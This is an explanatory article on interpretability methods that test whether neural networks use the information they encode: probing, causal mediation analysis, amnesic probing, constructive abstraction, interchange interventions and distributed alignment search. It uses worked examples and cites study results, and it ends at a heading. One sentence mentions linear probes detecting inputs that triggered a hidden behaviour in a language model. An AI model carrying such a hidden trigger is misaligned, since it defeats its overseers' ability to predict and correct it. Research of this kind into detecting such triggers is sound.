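# Constructive abstraction, causal mediation analysis and amnesic probing: three ways to test whether a neural network uses a representation

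## What is the difference between encoding information and using it?

Constructive abstraction, causal mediation analysis and amnesic probing are methods for testing whether a neural network uses information it contains. They belong to interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In each method, a researcher changes numbers inside the network while it runs and records what happens to the output. Researchers needed such tests because probing, an older technique, can show that a network contains information but cannot show that the information affects the output.

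### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using a set of weights, and passes on a new list. Each number the network computes this way for a given input is called an activation, and a group of activations treated as a unit is called a hidden vector. After training, the weights are the same for every input while the activations change, so any information specific to the current input must be in the activations.

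Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Each takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

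$$r'_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1}), \qquad r_\ell = r'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r'_\ell)$$

Here $r_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $r_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the initial token vectors and everything the components have added so far.

This design makes unused information likely. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what a component adds to the stream stays there until a later component cancels it, even if no later component uses it. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the weight matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A property such as grammatical number may therefore lie along a direction that involves thousands of activations, and a researcher who inspects them one at a time may never see it.

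### What a probe can establish

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a hidden vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run a trained model on sentences with known labels, such as the tense of the main verb, record the hidden vectors $h$ at some layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes $Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned, and picks the label with the highest score. If the probe does well on new sentences, the hidden vector encodes the property, meaning that the property can be read from it.

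Even as a measure of encoding, accuracy can mislead, because a flexible probe may memorise its training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that the same probe also be trained on randomly assigned labels. Linear probes tend to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, but for nonlinear probes the gap is often small, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from the model.

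Even if a probe passes this check, the procedure has not used the model's output, because the probe was trained only on the model's hidden vectors and a set of labels. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

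*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that a probe can detect information that could not have helped a network with its task. The researchers trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One group of networks saw only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. The researchers then probed the sentence vectors for tense, using other sentences in both tenses. In one architecture the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors, the score fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and nearly the same with and without the restriction on tense.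 In a further test, networks learned to compare the first letters of two artificial strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter c into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance.

These results concern only what training required. To find out whether altering the tense information inside a trained network would change its answers, researchers need to experiment on the network's internals.

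Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran an experiment of that kind on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took a probe that reads truthfulness from the model's hidden vectors. They then broke those vectors down into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive, though chance alone would have produced an overlap of fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The probe's weights were therefore a fair guide to where to look, but they could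 not show which of the features mattered to the model's answer.

The depth at which a probe succeeds can be just as uninformative. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe on the full hidden vector told the test tasks apart at every layer, but intervening along a single axis had its largest effect at layer 5.

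For some purposes, it is enough that a model encodes information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which linear probes identified, almost perfectly, the inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour in a language model. Probes can detect such inputs as long as the information is present, but explaining the behaviour requires knowing what the output depends on.

### Two networks that add three digits

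Two networks small enough to check by hand illustrate the difference between encoding information and using it. Networks A and B each take three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ and output their sum. Each has three hidden units, which compute the same values in both networks. Only the weights from the hidden units to the output differ.

| Hidden unit | Value | Output weight in A | Output weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
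| $h_1$ | $x+y$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | $x+y+z$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | $z$ | 1 | 0 |

Network A therefore outputs $h_1 + h_3$, and network B outputs $h_2$. On the input (1, 2, 3), both have the hidden vector (3, 6, 3) and output 6. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses network B to show how probing can mislead. Network A is a variant with different output weights.

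A probe can read $x+y$ from $h_1$ without error in both networks, because $h_1$ equals $x+y$. But $h_1$ affects the output only in A. More data would not reveal this difference, because the two networks have the same hidden vectors and outputs for all 1,000 possible inputs. Any method that only records the networks running normally must therefore give the same result for both.

### Causal models and interventions

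What separates A from B is how each would behave if something inside it were different. Causal models make this precise. In the definition that Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use, a causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a function for each variable inside the model that gives its value from the values of the others. Variables whose values come from outside, such as a network's input, have no function. For network A the functions are

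$$h_1 = x+y, \quad h_2 = x+y+z, \quad h_3 = z, \quad o = h_1 + h_3,$$

where $o$ is the output. For network B the last one is $o = h_2$, and the rest are the same.

An intervention overrides how a variable gets its value and recomputes everything that depends on it. To set $h_1$ to 5, we replace the function $h_1 = x+y$ with the constant 5 and leave the other functions unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), network A now outputs 5 + 3 = 8, but network B still outputs 6.

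Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose we run both networks on random digits and group the runs by the value of $h_1$. In both A and B, the output averages 7.5 when $h_1$ is 3 and 9.5 when $h_1$ is 5. In B, this association exists because $h_1$ and the output both depend on $x$ and $y$. Intervening on $h_1$ removes its dependence on $x$ and $y$, so any remaining effect on the output must come through $h_1$.

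Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable to a constant, from soft interventions, which replace the function that computes it. For example, a researcher can use a soft intervention to remove one direction from a hidden vector while the rest still varies with the input.

Outside computing, experiments of this kind face an obstacle that Pearl illustrates in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To learn how much of the drug's effect on one patient comes through aspirin, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give the patient exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. But the doctor can find out that amount only by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated.

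A researcher can run a neural network on one input, record every activation, run it on a second input, and then repeat the first run with a single activation taken from the second. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that the same individual can't be observed under two different treatments. Hidden influences aren't a problem either, because researchers can measure and change every variable in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where measurement and control are never perfect.

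A complete description of a network with billions of weights explains very little about its behaviour, even though the weights and functions in one sense give us all the causal facts. Researchers still have to find a smaller set of variables that accounts for the behaviour, and decide which changes to those variables would count as evidence.

### What "use" can mean

As a first definition, a model uses a property encoded in a hidden vector if changing that property in the vector changes the output in the way we would expect. The change has to be the expected one because scrambling a hidden vector will usually change the output too, and that shows only that the model has been damaged. In network A, raising $h_1$ by 2 raises the answer by 2, as it should if $h_1$ stands for a part of the sum.

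Millière and Buckner connect this to philosophical theories of representation. According to these theories, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Probing tests only the first condition. Setting $h_1$ to 5 in network A illustrates the other two, because the unit then holds a false value for $x+y$ and the answer is off by the same amount.

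The definition still allows different claims. One is that a particular component, here $h_1$, makes a difference to the output, which is true in A but not in B. Causal mediation analysis tests such claims by measuring how much of the effect of an input change reaches the output through a chosen part of the network. Pearl supplied the definitions in 2001, and Vig and colleagues applied them to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators.

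A claim can also be about information, regardless of where the network stores it. Both networks depend on the sum of $x$ and $y$, since neither could give the right total without it. Deleting $h_1$ from network B would not remove that information, because $h_2 - h_3$ also equals $x+y$. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). The method takes a property that a probe can read from the hidden vector and edits the vector until the probe can no longer read it. The model then runs on from the edited vector, and the change in its behaviour measures how much it relied on the property.

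The most demanding claim is that a variable has a specific role in an algorithm. For example, the algorithm "Add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$" has the intermediate result $x + y$. In network A, the unit $h_1$ holds this result and passes it on. No single hidden unit does this in network B, where $h_2$ takes in all three digits at once. Beckers and Halpern defined constructive abstraction, a relation between causal models that specifies when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used it to test neural networks by swapping hidden vectors between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

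## What is constructive abstraction, and how is it tested in a neural network?

Constructive abstraction is a relation between a detailed, low-level causal model and a simpler, high-level one. When it holds, the result of an intervention on the high-level model matches the result of the corresponding intervention on the low-level one. In interpretability research, the low-level model is a neural network, and the high-level model is an algorithm that a researcher proposes as a description of the network.

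### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern tightened an earlier definition, exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed in 2017, to get this one. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign behind it can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, each person's vote and the total number of yes votes. The high-level model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 whose members react to the advertisements in the same way. Its variables are the two advertisements, each group's number of yes votes, and which side won.

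An exact transformation needs two functions. The first, $\tau$, turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model, here by adding up the votes in each group. The second, $\omega$, turns each low-level intervention that the researcher allows into a high-level one. For every allowed intervention, intervening on the low-level model and translating the outcomes with $\tau$ must give the same probability distribution as translating the intervention with $\omega$ and carrying it out on the high-level model. The voting models meet this condition if we allow interventions only on the advertisements, which appear in both models.

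Interventions on single voters have no counterpart in the high-level model. If we force voter 3 to vote yes, for example, the first group's total can be anything from 1 to 33, depending on the other 32 members. The high-level model can only leave the total alone, which also allows 0, or set it to one particular number. Forcing all 33 votes does have a counterpart, because it fixes the total.

Exact transformation is also too permissive, because even unrelated models can satisfy it if the probabilities are chosen conveniently. Beckers and Halpern take two such models, give each a single external condition with probability 1, and allow no interventions that change anything. Each model then has only one possible outcome. If $\tau$ sends every state of one model to the other's only outcome, the definition holds, and does so in both directions. A uniform transformation excludes such cases by requiring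 a match for every probability distribution over the low-level model's external conditions. This means the two routes must agree for each external condition separately, so probabilities no longer matter.

A uniform transformation still leaves the researcher free to choose $\omega$. Suppose two models have the same two binary variables, but $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in the first model and the variables are independent in the second. We allow only interventions on $X_1$ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If $\omega$ pairs the interventions that set $X_1$ to the same value, the results match, so each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in only one of them.

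The next relation in the sequence, called abstraction, removes this freedom by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if $\tau$ maps the states that the low-level intervention leaves possible exactly onto those that the high-level intervention leaves possible. In the two-variable example, $\tau$ changes nothing, so setting $X_1$ at the low level has to translate into setting $X_1$ at the high level, and this rules out the false match. Abstraction also requires every high-level state to have a low-level counterpart.

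Even so, a researcher can decide which interventions to consider. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. An intervention that sets all three low-level quantities translates into one that sets both energies. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, so it translates into leaving the high-level model unchanged, yet it changes both energies. The high-level model is an abstraction only if we disallow interventions on mass alone. Under strong abstraction, a researcher cannot exclude interventions that $\tau$ can translate. The two routes must agree for all of them, and their translations must include every possible intervention on the high-level variables.

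Constructive abstraction also requires $\tau$ to determine each high-level variable from a separate set of low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong abstractions always have this form, given a few minor technical conditions, but they had not proved it. They expect constructive abstraction to come up most often in practice.

### The definition

To state the definition, we divide the low-level variables into cells that do not overlap. Each high-level variable $X$ gets one cell, $\Pi_X$, and a leftover cell holds the variables that the high-level model ignores. A function $\pi_X$ turns the values of the cell $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. Together these functions make up $\tau$, and they also fix $\omega$. The choice of cells and functions is the alignment map. A high-level model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of a low-level model $L$ under this alignment if, for every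 input $x$ and every intervention $i$ on whole cells,

$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Here $L_i(x)$ stands for the values of all the variables in $L$ on input $x$ after the intervention $i$. On the left we intervene and then translate, and on the right we translate and then intervene.

Network A from the previous section computes $h_1 = x+y$, $h_2 = x+y+z$ and $h_3 = z$, and outputs $h_1 + h_3$. The proposed algorithm computes the intermediate variables $S = x+y$ and $W = z$, and outputs $S + W$. We align $S$ with $h_1$ and $W$ with $h_3$, and put $h_2$ in the leftover cell. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting $S$ to 5 in the algorithm gives 8, the same output that network A gave when we set $h_1$ to 5. Network B, whose output is $h_2$, still output 6 under that intervention, so the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of B under this alignment.

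Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging the variables in a cell into one, and merging values that are equivalent in the high-level model. In the voting example, merging the first group's votes produces one variable with $2^{33}$ values, or about 8.6 billion. Merging values then reduces these to 34 possible totals. They argue that the same framework covers mediation analysis and erasure as special cases.

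Because merging values discards information, the high-level model can have far fewer connections than the network. In a typical network, every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next, so any cell depends on the whole input. Suppose we move $h_2$ out of the leftover cell in network A and align $S$ with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. The cell now depends on $z$ through $h_2$. But $\pi_S$ uses only $h_1$, and the output doesn't depend on $h_2$, so the algorithm is still a constructive abstraction and $S$ still depends only on $x$ and $y$. Geiger, Lu and colleagues note that this property makes constructive abstraction suitable for neural networks, since a densely connected network can have a simple causal structure at the higher level.

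### Interchange interventions

For a trained network, nobody knows the functions $\pi_X$ in advance, and thousands of activations have too many possible settings to try them all. Geiger, Lu and colleagues deal with both problems by taking the settings from the network itself. They first propose a high-level model and choose a hidden vector that might represent one of its variables. They then run interchange interventions, in which the network processes a base input with the chosen hidden vector replaced by its value on a source input. In the high-level model, they likewise replace the corresponding variable with its value on the source input, and they compare the two outputs.

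In their addition example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the source input, the algorithm's variable $S$ is 4 + 5 = 9. Using this value in the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the hypothesis predicts that the network will output 12. In network A, the unit $h_1$ is 9 on the source input and $h_3$ is 3 on the base input, and the output is 12. Network B outputs 6 instead of the predicted 12.

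Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues construct $\pi_S$ by running both models on the same inputs, so they never have to write it down. They assign each resulting hidden vector the value that the high-level variable takes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same hidden vector but different high-level values, no such function exists and the hypothesis is false.

A complete test includes every pair of base and source inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs for each intermediate variable. It also includes replacing $S$ and $W$ together, with values from two different source inputs.

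Some of these pairs provide very little evidence. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (2, 1, 9), $S$ is 3 on both inputs, so the intervention doesn't change the algorithm's output and even network B passes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore single out "impactful" pairs, for which the intervention changes the high-level model's output. In network B, 6.7% of all pairs pass the test for $h_1$, and none of them is impactful. The pass rate is low because the sum can take 28 different values. In a task with only three possible answers, a network that ignores the hidden vector could pass much more often.

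### Testing a language model for a tree-shaped algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the sentence-pair task used in the tense experiments described earlier. Their dataset, MQNLI, consists of artificial sentence pairs with many quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm produces the correct labels. It works out the relations between corresponding words, combines these into relations between phrases, and continues up to the whole sentences. The algorithm supplies hypotheses about how a successful network might work.

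They trained two networks, BERT and a BiLSTM, on a split of the data with just enough examples to determine the right answers. BERT is a transformer that had already been trained on ordinary English text. The BiLSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, started from random weights. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but BERT scored 88.5% on the test set and the BiLSTM 46.3%. Without its earlier training on English, BERT reached only about 49%.

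To find out whether BERT had learned the tree, the researchers tested 13 simplified algorithms. Each one computes a single intermediate relation, such as the one between the object noun phrases "stale bread" and "bread", and uses it to produce the final label. The networks had also learned to label such phrase pairs during training, so they could be expected to encode these relations. The interchange interventions tested whether BERT used the relations to label whole sentences. For each relation, the researchers tried dozens of locations in the network and reported the best.

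They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs at each location. They did not expect every intervention to succeed, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which all of them did, in both directions. On such a set, the simplified algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. They required the set to contain at least one impactful pair to ensure that it involved the variable.

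The best result was for the object noun phrases, where the abstraction held on 383 of the 1,000 examples at the fourth of BERT's 12 layers, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. For the other 12 relations, the largest sets on which it held contained between 55 and 214 examples. In the BiLSTM, no set had more than 25.

Requiring only one impactful pair is lenient, because a set of 383 examples contains over 73,000 pairs, and the variable might make no difference in most of them. But the BiLSTM's sets were tiny under the same rule, which suggests that large sets are hard to obtain by accident. The researchers also tried algorithms in which the intermediate variable combined slightly different words, and all of these did worse, though some only slightly. When they added the first sentence's subject noun to the variable, the abstraction still held on 372 examples. The evidence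 that BERT computes something like the object relation is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly which words go into it.

They also trained probes to detect the same relation. The probes succeeded at nearly every location, even after a correction for what a probe can learn from random labels, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few. So at most of the locations where BERT encodes the relation, the relation, as the algorithm describes it, does not seem to affect the final label.

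### Interchange intervention accuracy

Later studies mostly report a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For the variable $S$ and the unit $h_1$, it is 100% in network A and 6.7% in network B. If the base and source inputs are always identical, IIA equals ordinary accuracy, because the interventions change nothing inside the network. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but a low IIA, as network B does. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the method's developers describe the solutions such networks find as good but unsystematic when judged against the high-level model.

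A graded measure is useful because simple models of complicated systems are rarely exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for predicting and controlling them. They extend the definition of abstraction to such cases with a measure based on the largest disagreement between the two routes over all interventions. IIA is an average, so a high score can hide a kind of input on which the hypothesis always fails, and the score changes with the mix of inputs the researcher samples. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, because the share of pairs that pass without being impactful varies by task.

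### Variables that do not line up with units

So far each high-level variable has had its own set of units. But networks often spread several variables over the same units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the problem with a network that computes "P and Q". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees:

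$$h_1 = \cos(20°)\,x_1 - \sin(20°)\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = \sin(20°)\,x_1 + \cos(20°)\,x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is greater than zero, and it is correct on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ represents P and $h_2$ represents Q.

The base input is (0, 1), where P is false, and the source input is (1, 1), where P is true. Replacing P in the algorithm with its source value gives "true and true", so the predicted answer is "true". In the network, we replace $h_1$ with its source value, 0.60, and leave $h_2$ at its base value, 0.94. The sum 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, which is negative, so the network answers "false". The test fails because each hidden unit depends on both P and Q. If we first rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its coordinates become $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value then gives (1, 1), which rotates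 forward to hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum exceeds 1.8, so the network answers "true", as predicted.

In a real network, the right rotation is unknown. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns it. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden vectors on the base and source inputs, and let $R$ be a rotation matrix. The network continues its computation from

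$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R^{\top} D_k R\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $D_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. In other words, the method rotates both vectors, copies $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, adjusts $R$ until the outputs match the high-level model's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

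The researcher has to choose $k$, the number of coordinates that the variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number as well. It does so by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source.

Strictly speaking, the high-level model is then a constructive abstraction of the network rewritten in the new coordinates. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that the rewriting loses no information, since a rotation can always be undone. Many other changes of coordinates can also be undone, but some are harder to justify than they look. For example, Network B passes every interchange test if we align $S$ with the difference $h_2 - h_3$ and $W$ with $h_3$. This raises the question of how much freedom we should have in choosing an alignment.

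Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks. In the first, a small network takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an IIA of 100%. In the second, a language model classifies whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, for a variable recording whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

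The two perfect scores had different explanations. In the language model, the researchers could split the supposed entailment variable into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second. Copying both words from the source input also copies the relation between them, so the interchange test succeeds even if the model has not yet computed that relation. The researchers could not split the variable this way in the network that compares objects, so that network did seem to compute equality and discard the objects. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a hidden vector contains enough information to fix the high-level variable's value and that the rest of the network responds accordingly, but not that the network has already computed the variable at that point.

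### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An IIA of 70% could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for distinguishing these cases. Like the BERT study, the method links two inputs if interchange interventions succeed in both directions, then looks for large groups of linked inputs. It accepts groups in which 98% of the possible links are present, so that a few failed interventions don't break up a large group. It then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This reveals what the inputs in a group have in common.

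They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a simple fact about whether two symbols match. DAS found a location at layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The method showed that the main group consisted mostly of inputs for which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, so the answer was the same as $o_3$. The location therefore carried $o_3$, and the original hypothesis had merged two variables that the network keeps separate. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula. It also ruled out "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which gives the same answers through different intermediate steps.

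The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. According to the hypothesis, it first works out the relevant statement's position in the list and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis held when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, but failed for the six in between. Other researchers had already found this pattern by inspecting each position, whereas the new method found it without researchers specifying position in advance. When a classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder to select new inputs, IIA among the selected inputs was 98%.

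A third test was less encouraging. Li and colleagues looked for the part of a hidden vector in Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and time zone. IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%. The method found groups with an IIA of around 98%, but one consisted mostly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these pairs are not impactful and would pass even if the model ignored the vector. A high IIA within a group supports the hypothesis only if the variable varies within that group.

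Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single intermediate variable, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact. The method also needs a task, a hypothesis and an alignment to start from.

### What a successful test establishes

If every interchange intervention succeeds, Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that the aligned hidden vector carries the value of the high-level variable and that the network's output depends on that value, which a probe can't show. They also conclude that the vector has the same role in the network as the variable has in the algorithm. In network A, $h_1$ combines $x$ and $y$, and the network then combines the result with $z$.

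These conclusions apply only to the hypothesis and inputs tested. Each of the 13 algorithms in the BERT study had a single intermediate variable, and each held on a different set of examples, so together they do not show that BERT runs the complete tree algorithm on any sentence. For the object noun phrases, the conclusion covers only 383 of the 1,000 examples. BERT labelled all 1,000 correctly, so it must have labelled many of the other 617 in some way that the simplified algorithm does not describe.

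Beckers and Halpern's definition covers every possible setting of a cell, but interchange interventions test only the settings that some input produces. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call the weaker relation that these interventions can establish "interchange abstraction". It is constructive abstraction restricted to the values that the network itself produces.

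We can see the difference by adding a component to network A that forces the output to 0 whenever $h_1$ is greater than 18. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so the component never acts on a real input, and every interchange intervention still succeeds. But if we set $h_1$ to 25, the output is 0 whatever $z$ is. No value of $S$ has this effect in the algorithm, so no function $\pi_S$ that covers all settings of $h_1$ can make the two routes agree.

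Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving $\pi_S$ undefined for values that no input produces, so the modified network still counts as implementing the algorithm. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network adds digits, since $h_1$ is never 25 during addition. But the definition doesn't help someone who plans to control the network by pushing its activations beyond their usual range. Researchers can also run only a sample of the inputs in large networks, so the test may miss some values that ordinary inputs do produce.

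## Does a successful abstraction depend on how the alignment is chosen?

Network B, whose output is $h_2 = x+y+z$, passes every interchange test if we align $S$ with $h_2 - h_3$, even though it never adds $z$ to a stored value of $x+y$. To copy $S$ from a source input, we change $h_2 - h_3$ while keeping $h_3$ fixed. We then add $h_3$ to the new value of $S$ to get the new $h_2$. The algorithm's step of adding $z$ to $S$ therefore happens in our change of coordinates rather than in the network.

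Under the formal definition, an abstraction of a model carries over when we rewrite that model with an invertible change of coordinates, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost every hypothesis succeeds if researchers may use any invertible change of coordinates.

### The theorem and its conditions

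The theorem applies to the kind of abstraction that interchange interventions test. The researcher may transform each layer's activations with any invertible function before assigning coordinates to high-level variables. If five conditions hold, any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the same task.

One condition is that different inputs produce different hidden vectors at every layer. If two inputs share a hidden vector but differ in the value of a high-level variable, no map can recover that value from the vector. Networks A and B fail this condition because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same three hidden values, so neither network can match an algorithm that starts by adding $y$ and $z$. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the condition with probability 1, ignoring rounding.

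For each possible output, every layer must also have some setting of its hidden vector that makes the network produce that output. Some language models may lack such a setting for certain tokens, though this seems rare in practice. The remaining conditions are easier to meet. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. The network must have enough layers and units to give each high-level variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with one coordinate left over in each layer. The network must also solve the task, because otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without an intervention.

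### Why the proof works

The proof builds the alignment map as a kind of lookup table. For example, suppose we add a fourth hidden unit to network B, $h_4 = y$, with an output weight of 0. Each of the 1,000 inputs then has its own hidden vector. We define a map that sends the hidden vector for the input (1, 2, 3) to (123, 123, 123, 123), and does the same for the other inputs. Any one coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can calculate any variable of any algorithm from it.

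Suppose the first coordinate carries $S$, and we copy it from the source input (4, 5, 9) into the base input (1, 2, 3). The result is (459, 123, 123, 123). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden vector it stands for. The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose a hidden vector with $h_2 = 12$, and the network outputs 12. Infinitely many hidden vectors have $h_2 = 12$, because the other three units can take any value. Each mixed combination can therefore have its own hidden vector, which keeps the map invertible.

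An algorithm that first adds $y$ and $z$ predicts 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 for the same pair. It passes if we instead choose a hidden vector with $h_2 = 15$. In both cases we worked out the algorithm's prediction ourselves and stored it in the map. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinate to preserve the information that later layers need.

### Alignments in untrained networks

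Training may fail to find a map even if one provably exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest left the hidden units unchanged, the next were linear maps of the kind DAS uses, and the most flexible were invertible neural networks.

The first experiment used the object-equality task from the original DAS study. The network had three layers of 16 units and solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality variables dropped substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights.

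The second task was indirect object identification, or working out who receives something in a sentence. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so the theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can.

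Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This pattern might suggest that training makes the variable linear, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally.

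For the equality task, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object had an IIA of around 50% with every kind of map. An invertible network could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but it never got above 55% on the full set of 1.28 million. According to the theorem, a suitable map exists, but it was probably too complicated for a network of that size to learn.

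### Restricting the map

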